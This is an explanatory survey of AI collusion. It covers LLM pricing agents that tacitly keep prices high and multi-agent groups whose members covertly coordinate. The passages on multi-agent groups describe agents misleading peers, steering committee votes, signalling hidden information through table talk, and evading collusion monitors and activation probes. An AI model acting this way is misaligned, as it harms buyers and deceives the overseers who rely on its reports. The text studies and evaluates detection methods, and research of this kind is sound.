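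Sethi argues that the usual excuses for tacit collusion fail when programs set prices, because experts can examine a program and a court can order the firm to use a different one. Choosing a collusive program would then be the extra step that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful *tacit agreement*, a category courts already recognise.

Sethi proposes a separate test for each way programs might collude. If programmers wrote the strategy themselves, experts could find it in the code. If the program learned it, experts could run the program in a simulated market and look for rewards and punishments. If rivals share a supplier, economists could check whether the average price rises with the number of subscribers, as Harrington suggests.

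Reading the code would work for a crude program, although a rule such as "match any price cut at once" may be either a threat or ordinary competition. The simulation test has more serious problems. Researchers with complete access to Q-learning programs still disagree about whether the programs punish each other. The result would also depend on which partner the tester chose, because such programs mostly stop overcharging when paired with an unfamiliar one.

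The subscriber test, on the other hand, looks better under Sethi's theory than under Harrington's. The test can give the same result for learned collusion as for an agreement to adopt the software, but this no longer matters if both are unlawful. Growing demand could still lead to a wrong result.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that near-monopoly pricing is possible without threats, which is a harder case for Sethi. An agreement takes two parties, and if one seller is only responding well to the other's prices, it's hard to see how that seller has agreed to anything.

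Critics worry more about the risk to honest firms. The International Center for Law & Economics asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would be breaking the law. The judges called the warning "well taken" but said the hotels' case was different because the hotels had allegedly pooled private data and trusted each other not to undercut. This distinction protects the petrol stations because they don't pool non-public data, but Sethi thinks an agreement can be unlawful without such data. If Sethi is right, firms need some other assurance that they won't be sued for using good software. The court also cited research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker in which better demand forecasts increase firms' temptation to undercut each other, so deterring firms from using forecasting software could raise prices.

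Sethi replies that a ban on collusive designs would not have this drawback because it would leave the useful ones alone. That would be true if the test for collusion never made mistakes, but nobody has measured the false-positive rate of the proposed simulation test on real pricing software. A false positive could be expensive for the company accused, because private claimants in American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses.

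Much of the disagreement is therefore about the penalty. An order to replace a program that fails an audit would cost an honest firm relatively little, particularly if programs with low regret are as easy to obtain as Hartline says. Triple damages for prices that nobody planned would require much better evidence. An authority can impose either remedy only if there is a firm to impose it on, and there may not be one if an AI agent has no known operator.

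## Market experiments with language-model agents

An order to replace a collusive pricing program is useful only if investigators can recognise one. Unlike a Q-learning program, an agent built on a language model can write out reasons for its prices, which investigators can examine. But they have less time to detect collusion, because language-model agents often settle on high prices in fewer than 200 rounds, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs took hundreds of thousands.

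Most of the experiments use Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, in which each unit costs the seller 1. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is about 1.93. A separate agent sets each seller's price. In every round, the agent receives a prompt with its goal, its cost, recent prices and its own past profits, but no formula for how sales depend on prices. It replies with a price and usually a short plan. The next prompt includes that plan because the model has no other memory. The agents can't send each other messages.

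### A sentence that changed the price

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, recounts that Fish and colleagues first tested candidate models as monopolists. A model that can't find a good price without competitors is unlikely to reveal much about strategy. They chose GPT-4 and had two GPT-4 agents compete in 300-round runs, with 21 runs for each of two prompts.

Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit and to explore many pricing strategies. The *profitability prompt* also told them not to do anything that undermines profitability. The *undercutting prompt* instead suggested trying risky or aggressive options and noted that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

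Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were clearly higher with the profitability prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price. The undercutting prompt didn't supply missing economic knowledge, since agents with the profitability prompt also had the information that lower prices sell more.

Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' plans. Agents with the profitability prompt wrote more often about avoiding a price war. To test whether such writing affected prices, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and reran the market from that point. Prices were significantly higher. This is much better evidence than a word count because the researchers changed the text and then observed the price.

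Their evidence of actual punishment is weaker. They estimated how closely an agent's price follows its rival's previous price, after controlling for the agent's own previous price. A 10-cent cut by the rival lowered the agent's next price by about 1 cent with the profitability prompt and about a fifth of a cent with the undercutting prompt. These responses can't establish punishment, because the demand formula implies that a seller simply maximising its profit in each round would respond to the same cut by lowering its price about 4 cents.

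Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with the profitability prompt, although they were further from the monopoly level than before. This time, the agents followed their rivals more closely with the undercutting prompt, which produced the lower prices.

### Dividing up products

Agents can also avoid competition by selling different products. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 decided how much of two products to supply. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. Without communicating, each withdrew from the product its rival made more cheaply.

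This specialisation is partly efficient, so an investigator needs to know how much of it to expect under competition. Suppose a product's price is 12 minus the total quantity supplied, and one firm's unit cost is 2 while the other's is 4. If both compete, they supply 4 and 2 units at a price of 6. If the high-cost firm withdraws, the other supplies 5 units at a price of 7. If there is a second product with the costs reversed, and each firm withdraws from the product it makes at the higher cost, each firm's total profit rises from 20 to 25.

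After the withdrawal, most tests have little to examine, because there are no rival prices to compare and no undercutting. A regret audit could still work in principle, because the high-cost firm would earn 2.25 by supplying 1.5 units to the market it left. But if the firm never supplies anything there, its records don't show what it could have earned.

### Agents that differ in patience, data or size

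These experiments mostly paired identical agents, which may make coordination unrealistically easy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one difference between agents at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and running each condition ten times.

Their theory starts with a seller deciding whether to undercut its rival. In the earlier market with prices of 4 and 6, a seller that drops from 6 to 4 alone gains 4 in that round. If its rival then charges 4 permanently, the seller loses 4 in every later round. The cut isn't profitable if the seller values profit in the next round at least half as much as profit in this one. If the rival notices only one cut in four, that threshold rises to 80%. Both sellers have to be patient enough, so one impatient or poorly informed seller can spoil the arrangement.

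Keppo and colleagues made agents patient or impatient by stating in the prompt how much future profit counts. They also repeated some conditions with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. The table gives average prices relative to the competitive price.

| Pair of agents | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one impatient | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
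| Both impatient | about 0% | −29% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | +21% | not tested |

In one run with unequal data, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at 1.60. The other tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually moved to 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. The results for DeepSeek-R1 fit the theory well. With GPT-5-mini, differences between the agents also lowered prices, but both mixed pairs still charged more than the joint-monopoly price, so it seems too optimistic to call collusion fragile for this newer model.

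A difference in model size hardly affected the price, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held a steady price and the smaller one gradually moved towards it.

Pairing a language model with a trained Q-learning program prevented a stable high price. Keppo and colleagues conclude that having different algorithms in a market protects competition, because the Q-learning program can't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. But pairing two Q-learning programs that weren't trained together also disrupts high prices, so the lack of joint training may matter more than the type of algorithm.

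The reported effect of adding sellers needs a correction. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and found prices 36%, 11% and 3% above it with three, four and five sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The same demand formula puts it at about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31, which makes the overcharges 46%, 23% and 15%. Four sellers therefore overcharged by about as much as two, and three reached the joint-monopoly price. However, four sellers moved only 42% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, compared with 73% for two.

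### Models from several developers

*Who Leads and Who Collects* tests a more realistic kind of variety by running four sellers in a market on inexpensive models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds.

When all four sellers used the same model, the profit-gain index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano. The GPT index was negative because the agents priced too high, not because they competed. They charged an average of 2.62, far above the joint-monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers, and lost so many customers that profits fell below the competitive level. A screen based only on profits would not flag this market, although buyers were worse off than under a cartel.

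Mixing models made little difference on average, with an index of 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others. The particular combination seemed to matter more:

| Sellers | Index in the mixed market | Average index when each model meets only itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| One of each model | 0.02 | 0.40 |

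The suggested reason is the agents' opening prices and when they stop adjusting them. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, and then both models largely stopped changing them. In a market with two Gemini agents, prices therefore start high and stop changing before they have fallen very far. This account fits the data, but the individual comparisons are uncertain. After a correction for testing seven mixtures, only the market with one of each model differed significantly, and only on one of two tests.

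In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents kept prices up, but the DeepSeek agents benefited more. The Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79, and this small gap shifted about a quarter of the available collusive gain to the DeepSeek agents. An authority that looks for the seller that gained most might therefore accuse the one that was undercutting. This pattern may not be general, because the larger model in Keppo and colleagues' mixed pair led the price up and then undercut its follower.

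How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it buys. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose one price per round after reading the full price history, including their rivals' prices, kept prices high. Other agents read a summary of their own profits every 25 rounds and replied with a probability for each possible price. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. When the researchers mixed the two set-ups, one agent could hold a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, with both still charging more than cost.

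### Which tests would have flagged these markets

In a simulation, we can use the demand formula to calculate exactly how much profit an agent missed. The table uses this calculation to compare a price test with a regret audit. The last column gives the extra profit a seller could have made in one round by choosing its best price while the others kept theirs.

| Outcome | Price above the competitive level | Profit missed, as a share of actual profit |
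|---|---|---|
| Two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents at 1.80 | 22% | 11% |
| Agent at 1.55 that sees its rival's prices | 5% | under 1% |
| Its rival at 1.60, which doesn't | 9% | 3% |
| Four agents at the joint-monopoly price of 2.05 | 54% | 77% |
| Four Gemini agents at 3.00 | 125% | about 1,500% |

Both tests would flag the clearest cases. Their results would be less clear for the pair with unequal data, where the price is somewhat high but each seller is responding fairly well to the other. The last row shows that larger regret does not necessarily mean more successful collusion. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave, although a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned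 about 16 times as much.

A test that forces a price cut and checks for retaliation would probably have missed much of the overpricing. After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price after 22% of new undercuts and Claude agents after 18%, compared with about half in the first 30 rounds. Almost every pair of Q-learning programs retaliated in forced-cut tests. The comparison is imperfect because the language-model agents faced undercuts from rivals instead of a tester, and these could be as small as one cent. A large cut might provoke a stronger response.

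Dependence tests have the opposite problem: prices can move too little. Once prices settled, all four sellers often charged the same price to the cent for the rest of the run. The variance screen would flag that immediately, but a correlation between price changes can't be calculated if no price changes. Even if prices kept changing, the correlation would be hard to interpret, since even separate deployments of one model can bid slightly alike.

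The regret audit looks best in theory, but an auditor who doesn't know the demand formula needs the agent to vary its price randomly. The audit therefore can't be used on an agent that has frozen its price. Bichler and colleagues' probability-based set-up would help, because the seller draws its prices from stated probabilities, which it can log, but a few hundred rounds would still be far too few for the audit's formal guarantees to hold.

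### What the agents write down

If an agent explains each price, an investigator may hope to read the explanations instead of using these statistics. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested one version of this idea by comparing what agents said influenced their prices with what the data showed. They ran nine language models in markets with two sellers and eight of those models in markets with three. Every seller in a market used the same model.

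For the two-seller markets, another language model read each round's reasoning and extracted claims such as "my competitor's price affects my profit". Lee and Park kept the claims that appeared in at least five of the 300 rounds. They then looked for links in the numerical data, mainly by testing for *Granger causality*, meaning that past values of one variable help to predict the next value of another. If the reasoning and the data each contain four links, and three of these are shared, the overlap is three of five distinct links. The final score, from 0 to 1, also depends on whether the shared links run in the same direction.

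GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.94, and a profit-gain index of 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to monopoly profits, with an index of 0.98, but its score was 0.68. Across the nine models, truthful reasoning was not significantly related to high prices.

Truthful reasoning might look innocent. An agent may write that its rival charged 1.80, that a lower price could start a series of cuts, and that it will therefore stay at 1.80. Each statement could be true, and an honest seller might consider the same facts. The agent would pass a check that its stated reasons are its real ones, because that check doesn't test whether the resulting price is too high.

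Lee and Park's results do not establish their subtitle's claim that monitoring reasoning cannot detect collusion. They acknowledge that a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. They measured whether explanations were accurate, not how often a reader looking for coordination would find it. Their separate measure of intent can also miss coordination. It counts a price as cooperative if it is above the rival's last price and competitive if it is below, so two agents that both stay at the monopoly price count as neutral.

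In the markets with three sellers, Lee and Park tested whether each seller's past prices helped predict the others'. All six possible predictive links appeared in five of GPT-5's six runs. In a representative run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more collusive, only one link appeared. Links also appeared among models that charged less than the competitive price. An investigator who ranked these markets by how much sellers' prices predicted one another would therefore rank their harm poorly.

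Searching agents' notes for suspicious words is also an unreliable way to detect collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, words such as "collude" or "collusion" appeared in 34% of DeepSeek's notes, 21% of Claude's and 0.1% of GPT-5 nano's. Yet the Claude-only markets were much more collusive than the DeepSeek-only ones, and the GPT-only markets had the highest average price. Half of the DeepSeek-only markets settled near the competitive price, but the agents in them still described the result as tacit collusion.

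### Penalties in a simulated market

Garra tested whether a regulator could bring prices down without reading the reasoning at all. In every round, the simulated regulator compared the average price with the competitive and monopoly prices to set a probability of detection. It also kept a running total of each seller's overcharges. The profit shown to an agent was

profit after penalty = ordinary profit − probability of detection × accumulated overcharges

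If a seller earned 30, had accumulated overcharges of 50 and faced a 3% chance of detection, its agent would see a profit of 28.50. Nobody told the agents about the penalty, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had worked it out.

With the profitability prompt, the average price without regulation was 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The hidden penalty reduced this to 8%. A prompt that only warned the agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 24%. Adding a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47 pushed the agents' prices below the competitive level for a three-seller market. Each figure comes from seven runs of one model, and Garra treats the results as exploratory.

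The penalty experiment shows that the agents respond to lower profits, but not that they respond to the law, since they didn't know anyone was enforcing it. The regulator also knew the correct competitive price and could penalise every overcharge immediately. This is more like the electricity operators' offer limits than antitrust enforcement, where a case may take years. If costs rose and the regulator kept using the old competitive price, it would penalise sellers that were competing.

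Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether instructions are enough to prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, and two patient agents then charged 1.04, barely more than cost. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested other models in Lin and colleagues' market and found that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. The models, markets and wording all differed, so any of them could explain the conflicting results. An authority relying on instructions would also have to verify that a firm was using the approved one.

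### From simulated sellers to real ones

The simulated sellers have fixed costs and nearly identical products, and customers always respond to prices in the same way. In a real shop, a price 22% above an estimated competitive level might mean only that the estimate left out a cost. Keppo and colleagues note that researchers do not yet have large-scale market data because firms have only recently started using language models for pricing.

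The models also change faster than researchers can test them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and even the September 2026 experiment with models from four developers used small ones with their reasoning set to the minimum. The newer or larger model often charged more in these studies, as GPT-5-mini did compared with DeepSeek-R1, but the models compared usually came from different developers too. Researchers also can't be sure that a model stays the same during an experiment, because its developer can change it without notice. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports runs from two consecutive days. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5 nano lowered the index by 0.30 on the first day and raised it by 0.43 on the second. With ten runs a day, this difference may have been due to chance.

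A published ranking of collusive models would therefore be a poor basis for enforcement. An authority that suspects a seller would learn more by rerunning that seller's agent, with the same model version, prompt and data, against several rivals. It could then restart the test from an earlier point and change one thing at a time, as Fish and colleagues did with the agents' notes.

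## Monitors for groups of AI agents that work or review together

The pricing agents in these experiments were supposed to compete, so any sign of cooperation between them was suspicious. Companies also run groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate, for example to write software, schedule patients or check one another's work. These agents share information, divide up tasks and often agree, so a test that flagged this behaviour would flag every group that works properly.

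There is also no competitive price to compare these groups with. The nearest substitute is the aim that the operator gave the group. A *coalition* is a subset of agents acting together for an aim that the whole group or its overseer does not share, so it does wrong only relative to the assigned aim. Two agents that privately agree to approve each other's code without testing it are not doing their job, but a log of who messaged whom might look the same as if they had legitimately agreed which of them would test which part of a program.

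An overseer can look for a coalition in what the agents do, what they write, or the internal numbers a language model uses to produce its text.

### Measuring a coalition by its results

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) expresses the group's aim as a formula. In its simulated workplaces, agents act for software engineers choosing tickets from a shared list, hospital departments scheduling patients and sharing supplies, or colleagues arranging meetings. The agents discuss their plans and then act. The formula scores the result and credits part of the total to each agent. The researchers can therefore calculate what an agent would have earned from a different choice, without the random experiments that calibrated regret requires a pricing program to run.

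The group's *overall regret* is the gap between the best total it could have scored and its actual total. A large gap may only mean that the agents are bad at the task, so the researchers also look at who lost. An agent's own regret is the extra credit it could have earned by acting differently while everybody else's actions stayed the same. The *coalition advantage* compares these losses:

coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it

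Suppose agents A and B falsely tell C and D that the easiest tickets are already taken. A and B could each have earned 1 more point by choosing differently, C 4 more, and D 2 more. The average regret is 3 outside the coalition and 1 inside it, so the coalition advantage is 2.

Coalition advantage can miss a private deal that leaves the other agents with no better choice. Say there are four tickets, worth 10, 9, 4 and 3 points to whoever takes them, and two agents that claim the same ticket incur a heavy penalty. A and B agree to take the best two. C and D take the rest, and nobody can gain by switching, so the coalition advantage is zero. Overall regret is also zero, because the total is 26 no matter who takes which ticket. The deal does no harm if the operator only wants the tickets done, but if the operator also wants the work divided fairly, the formula has to include fairness before either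 measure can detect the deal.

The hospital experiments show why an overseer needs to measure both overall regret and coalition advantage. Some coalitions included the agent that controls shared supplies. When the researchers told such a coalition to benefit itself without lowering the total, overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as without collusion. The coalition usually had a positive advantage, which an overseer who watched only the total would have missed. When the researchers told the coalition to damage the hospital even if it harmed itself, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalition advantage does not reliably detect that kind of sabotage because the saboteurs lose as well.

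Both measures require a formula for the group's aim, and few real jobs have one. The auditor also has to know which agents to test as a coalition. A group of six contains 15 possible pairs, and at least one will usually come out ahead by luck.

### When talk and action disagree

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether agents collude when nobody asks them to. In tests with 19 language models, they gave two agents in a group a private channel and compared the results with those of a group that had only a public one. In a second version, they also told the two agents to maximise their combined reward. Another language model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

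| Change compared with a public channel only | Private channel, no instruction | Private channel, told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude unprompted, but the count of 11 out of 19 models only weakly supports this. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about a third of the time. At least 15 would rise only about 1% of the time, so the effect of the instruction is much better established.

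A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate, which may help them do their jobs. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. One of their examples of unprompted collusion reads like ordinary teamwork. In it, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!"

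Models with larger increases in coalition advantage did not tend to show larger increases in how collusive their conversations looked. The correlation was −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it, and with only 19 models neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Some agents planned to collude in writing but often chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A plan may fail because the agents coordinate badly or have no useful action available. In the ticket experiments, colluders that claimed false authority or traded favours sometimes converged on the same ticket, and in the worst cases this more than doubled their regret.

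In other groups, the coalition gained although the judge found nothing suspicious in the conversation. That could be hidden collusion, luck or good teamwork. The judge's scores may also partly reflect writing style. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely and its score did not change, while models whose scores rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote at greater length and were more willing to coordinate. A written plan to collude is a useful warning even if it produces no gain, because the overseer can act on it before anyone is harmed. An unexplained gain on one task is harder to interpret, and the overseer would need to check whether the same agents keep gaining over many tasks.

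### Reading the transcript

To measure how often such judges are right, researchers need groups in which they know who is colluding. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B. Each committee discussed a case for four rounds and then voted on two options, only one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 of the runs, one or more members had private instructions to steer the committee towards the other option without anyone noticing. When there were two or more, they also shared a private channel. The judges saw only the public discussion.

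Another 1,900 runs contained no collusion, but many looked like it. In some, members used a private channel to make sure the committee examined the evidence properly. In others, a member openly preferred the worse option, or the chair announced that the worse option was cheaper. A judge that flags every private interest or unpopular argument would raise many false alarms on these runs.

Two language-model judges each had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote. Before the vote, both had an AUROC of only 0.67. With the cut-off set to allow 1% false alarms, the judge based on Qwen3-14B caught 10% of the attempts and the one based on Mistral-Small-24B caught 25%. If 20 of 1,000 committees were colluding, the Mistral judge would flag about 5 of them and 10 innocent ones, so about one flag in three would be right. Both judges are small models, and Mohsin and Rahman did not test the largest commercial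 ones, which might do better.

High scores after the vote were easy to achieve. A rule that flags a committee if anybody voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without a language model. This is partly circular, because the researchers count collusion as successful only if every colluder voted for that option. The rule detects nothing before the vote, when an overseer could still prevent the harm. It also works less well where honest groups make the same mistake. In a second task, agents decided whether to merge flawed code. Honest reviewers sometimes approved it too, and the rule caught only 15% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

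Before the vote, the public discussion often contained little evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option. Most of these attempts failed, and they made up only 19% of all successful attempts. When colluders did speak, their messages could read like those of honest, independent experts. One committee had to decide whether a state should fix security holes in its voting software before an election. Two members privately agreed to present the risk as low. In public, one of them acknowledged the holes, explained that they would be hard to exploit in practice, and said it would be prudent to take the vendor's word.

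Mohsin and Rahman recorded which option every member supported in every round and trained a classifier on these positions to estimate the most that any reader could learn. It caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, which shows that the positions alone reveal very little. The Mistral judge caught 25% and a classifier based on word counts caught 20%, so tone or wording must contain some information that the positions do not. Mohsin and Rahman are therefore wrong to treat 5% as an upper limit for monitors that read the public record.

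Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested judges on a harder task, a simulated blackjack game in which two of the four players secretly cooperated. One counted cards and signalled the count to the other through table talk. After seeing examples of collusion from a different task, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games. In principle, agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no one reading the text will find them.

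An operator that controls the agents' private channels can read them. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims against shared records. For example, an overseer that can see the stock records can easily catch a hospital agent that falsely reports a shortage. Monitoring the public discussion matters most when agents may have found a channel that the operator doesn't log.

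### Reading the agents' internal states

While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that works on these numbers instead of the words. To train one, researchers record the activations of agents that they know to be colluding or honest, and find the direction that best separates the two sets. A new agent's score is how far its activations lie along that direction:

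score = **z** · **d**

where **z** is the agent's list of activations, adjusted to a common scale, and **d** is the direction.

Rose and colleagues trained such probes on NARCBench, their set of simulated group tasks. The training tasks are 50 committee cases from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. Each committee has four agents, and two of them collude in half of the runs. The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining, on the blackjack game and on six other kinds of work, including code review and news writing.

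A monitor for a whole group has to combine evidence from all the agents, because an attack may look harmless in each agent's record. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues in which attacks divided among several agents got past monitors that checked each agent separately. Rose and colleagues compare five ways of combining the evidence. The simplest takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first method gives 3.0 and the second gives 2.8 − 0.3, or 2.5. If all four agents score 3.0, perhaps because the topic raises scores, the first method still gives 3.0, but the second gives zero. A third method measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another instead of using the scores.

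For each of four models, the best method reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the committees and 0.99 or 1.00 on the blackjack game. On the six other kinds of work, the best method's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 depending on the model.

However, an overseer would have to choose a method before knowing which was best. On blackjack games played by GPT-OSS-20B, the similarity of activations gave an AUROC of 0.99, while the difference between high and low scores gave 0.40, worse than guessing. On the six other kinds of work, with Qwen3-32B, the similarity of activations gave 0.48 and the difference in scores gave 0.88. Rose and colleagues expected something like this because statisticians know of no test that is best for every coalition size and signal strength.

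The probes were also less accurate in larger groups, except in blackjack, where detection remained almost perfect. With eight Qwen agents instead of four, the AUROC of the difference method on the six kinds of work fell from 0.88 to between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on the number of colluders. Using the highest score instead did no better.

A high AUROC may also hide poor performance when false alarms have to be rare. On the six kinds of work, Llama-3.1-70B's best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. That figure is uncertain because Mohsin and Rahman count at most 36 honest runs in this part of the benchmark, so a single false alarm already gives a rate of almost 3%.

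### Agents that received the instruction and refused

In NARCBench, the researchers told every colluder to collude and never gave that instruction to an honest agent. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent meant to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that refuse to collude. These agents received the same instruction and private-channel invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to take part, and they then told the others about that decision in private.

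A probe trained by the NARCBench method was no better than guessing at distinguishing colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. It also flagged 76% of agents with honest private instructions, but only 19% of those with no private instruction.

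Under European competition law, a travel agency in the Eturas case that knew of the message could still rebut the presumption of collusion by publicly objecting. These detectors can show that an agent received the message, but they don't account for whether it objected.

To address this, Mohsin and Rahman trained a new probe with refusers and the other innocent groups that resemble colluders among its innocent examples. The new probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, and it caught 86% of attempts before the vote with a 1% false alarm rate. But a refuser's prompt still differed from a colluder's by the note about refusing, so the probe might have learned to detect prompts that contained the instruction but not the note.

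To check, they removed the instruction and all private messages and reran the model on the same public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The same test gave 0.75 on code review and 0.77 and 0.80 with two other models, so the instruction explains most but not all of the result. Removing text also makes the inputs unlike the probe's training data, which could account for some of the fall.

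Other results support the same explanation. In some runs, agents received the instruction but made no private deal and did not vote for the colluders' option. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted. When used as a live alarm, the probe usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived.

The original comparison, between instructed colluders and uninstructed agents, is easy. A classifier given only the length and number of an agent's messages, its speaking position and the size of the committee reached an AUROC of 0.88 on that comparison, but only 0.54 when separating colluders from refusers. A developer can therefore make almost any monitor look good by reporting only the first comparison.

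### Detecting a decision

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations contain anything about the decision itself by instructing agents to collude and telling them that the choice was theirs. By the researchers' broadest definition, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell these groups apart can't rely on the instruction, since all the agents received it. The table compares this "choice probe" with the others.

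| Agents to tell apart | Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | NARCBench method | 0.46 |
| Colluders and refusers | Trained with refusers as innocent examples | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages removed | Trained with refusers as innocent examples | 0.61 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages removed | Choice probe | 0.73 |
| Agents that freely joined and agents that freely refused | Choice probe | 0.98 |
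| Agents with a collusive goal trained into them and agents with honest training | Trained with refusers as innocent examples | 0.995 |

The probe may have reached 0.98 by picking up a decision already stated in the text, since the model's input still included the private messages in which the agents had said whether they would take part. The 0.73 is better evidence that something about the decision remains in the activations, because that test removed those messages.

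This signal is too weak for a reliable alarm. The best version of the choice probe caught 45% of attempts before the vote, with a 1% false alarm rate. If 20 of 1,000 groups were colluding, it would flag 9 of them and about 10 of the other 980. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents coordinating in private, which suggests it partly detects agreement of any kind. Training it on more examples did not help.

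An agent can also have a collusive goal without being instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents such a goal by training their model further on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed. In a pilot, these agents voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while agents with honest extra training never did. The probe trained with refusers as innocent examples separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995. It still reached 0.991 with only public messages written before any coalition member had publicly argued for that option.

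However, the cut-off from the earlier experiments now raised too many false alarms. It flagged every run with the collusive goal, but also 21% of the runs with honest training and 28% of those with the original model. The choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the collusive goal. An operator could reset the cut-off using runs from the new setting, but only if it could be sure that those runs were honest. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected some other trace of the colluders' writing that the extra training left in the model.

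Mohsin and Rahman suggest that their probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, whether it came from an instruction or from training, though they stress that this is an interpretation they did not test directly. It fits another experiment, in which they erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. Collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts, compared with 41% normally and 43% when they erased a random direction. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The direction therefore seems to play some part in collusion without determining whether an agent colludes.

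An overseer's response should depend on whether an agent was only instructed to collude or decided to do so. If an attacker has slipped such an instruction into an agent's input, a probe that detects it is useful even if the agent refused, because the operator could then remove the instruction and check the other agents. Detecting the instruction does not show that the agent colluded, so replacing every flagged agent would also remove the ones that refused.

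The probes need access to activations, which a company that rents a model through an online service usually lacks, although the provider could run the probes on its behalf. Agents may also try to evade detection. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55% at the original cut-off. False alarms also almost disappeared, so lowering the cut-off recovered much of the loss. They did not train the agents to evade the probe, which would be a tougher test.

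### Agents that approve each other's work

Agents in a group can be too lenient with each other even without an instruction, a secret channel or a plan. This matters most when they review each other's work, because a reviewer that approves anything from its partner no longer works as a check. If one operator runs both agents, such leniency is a form of self-dealing, similar to a wash trade.

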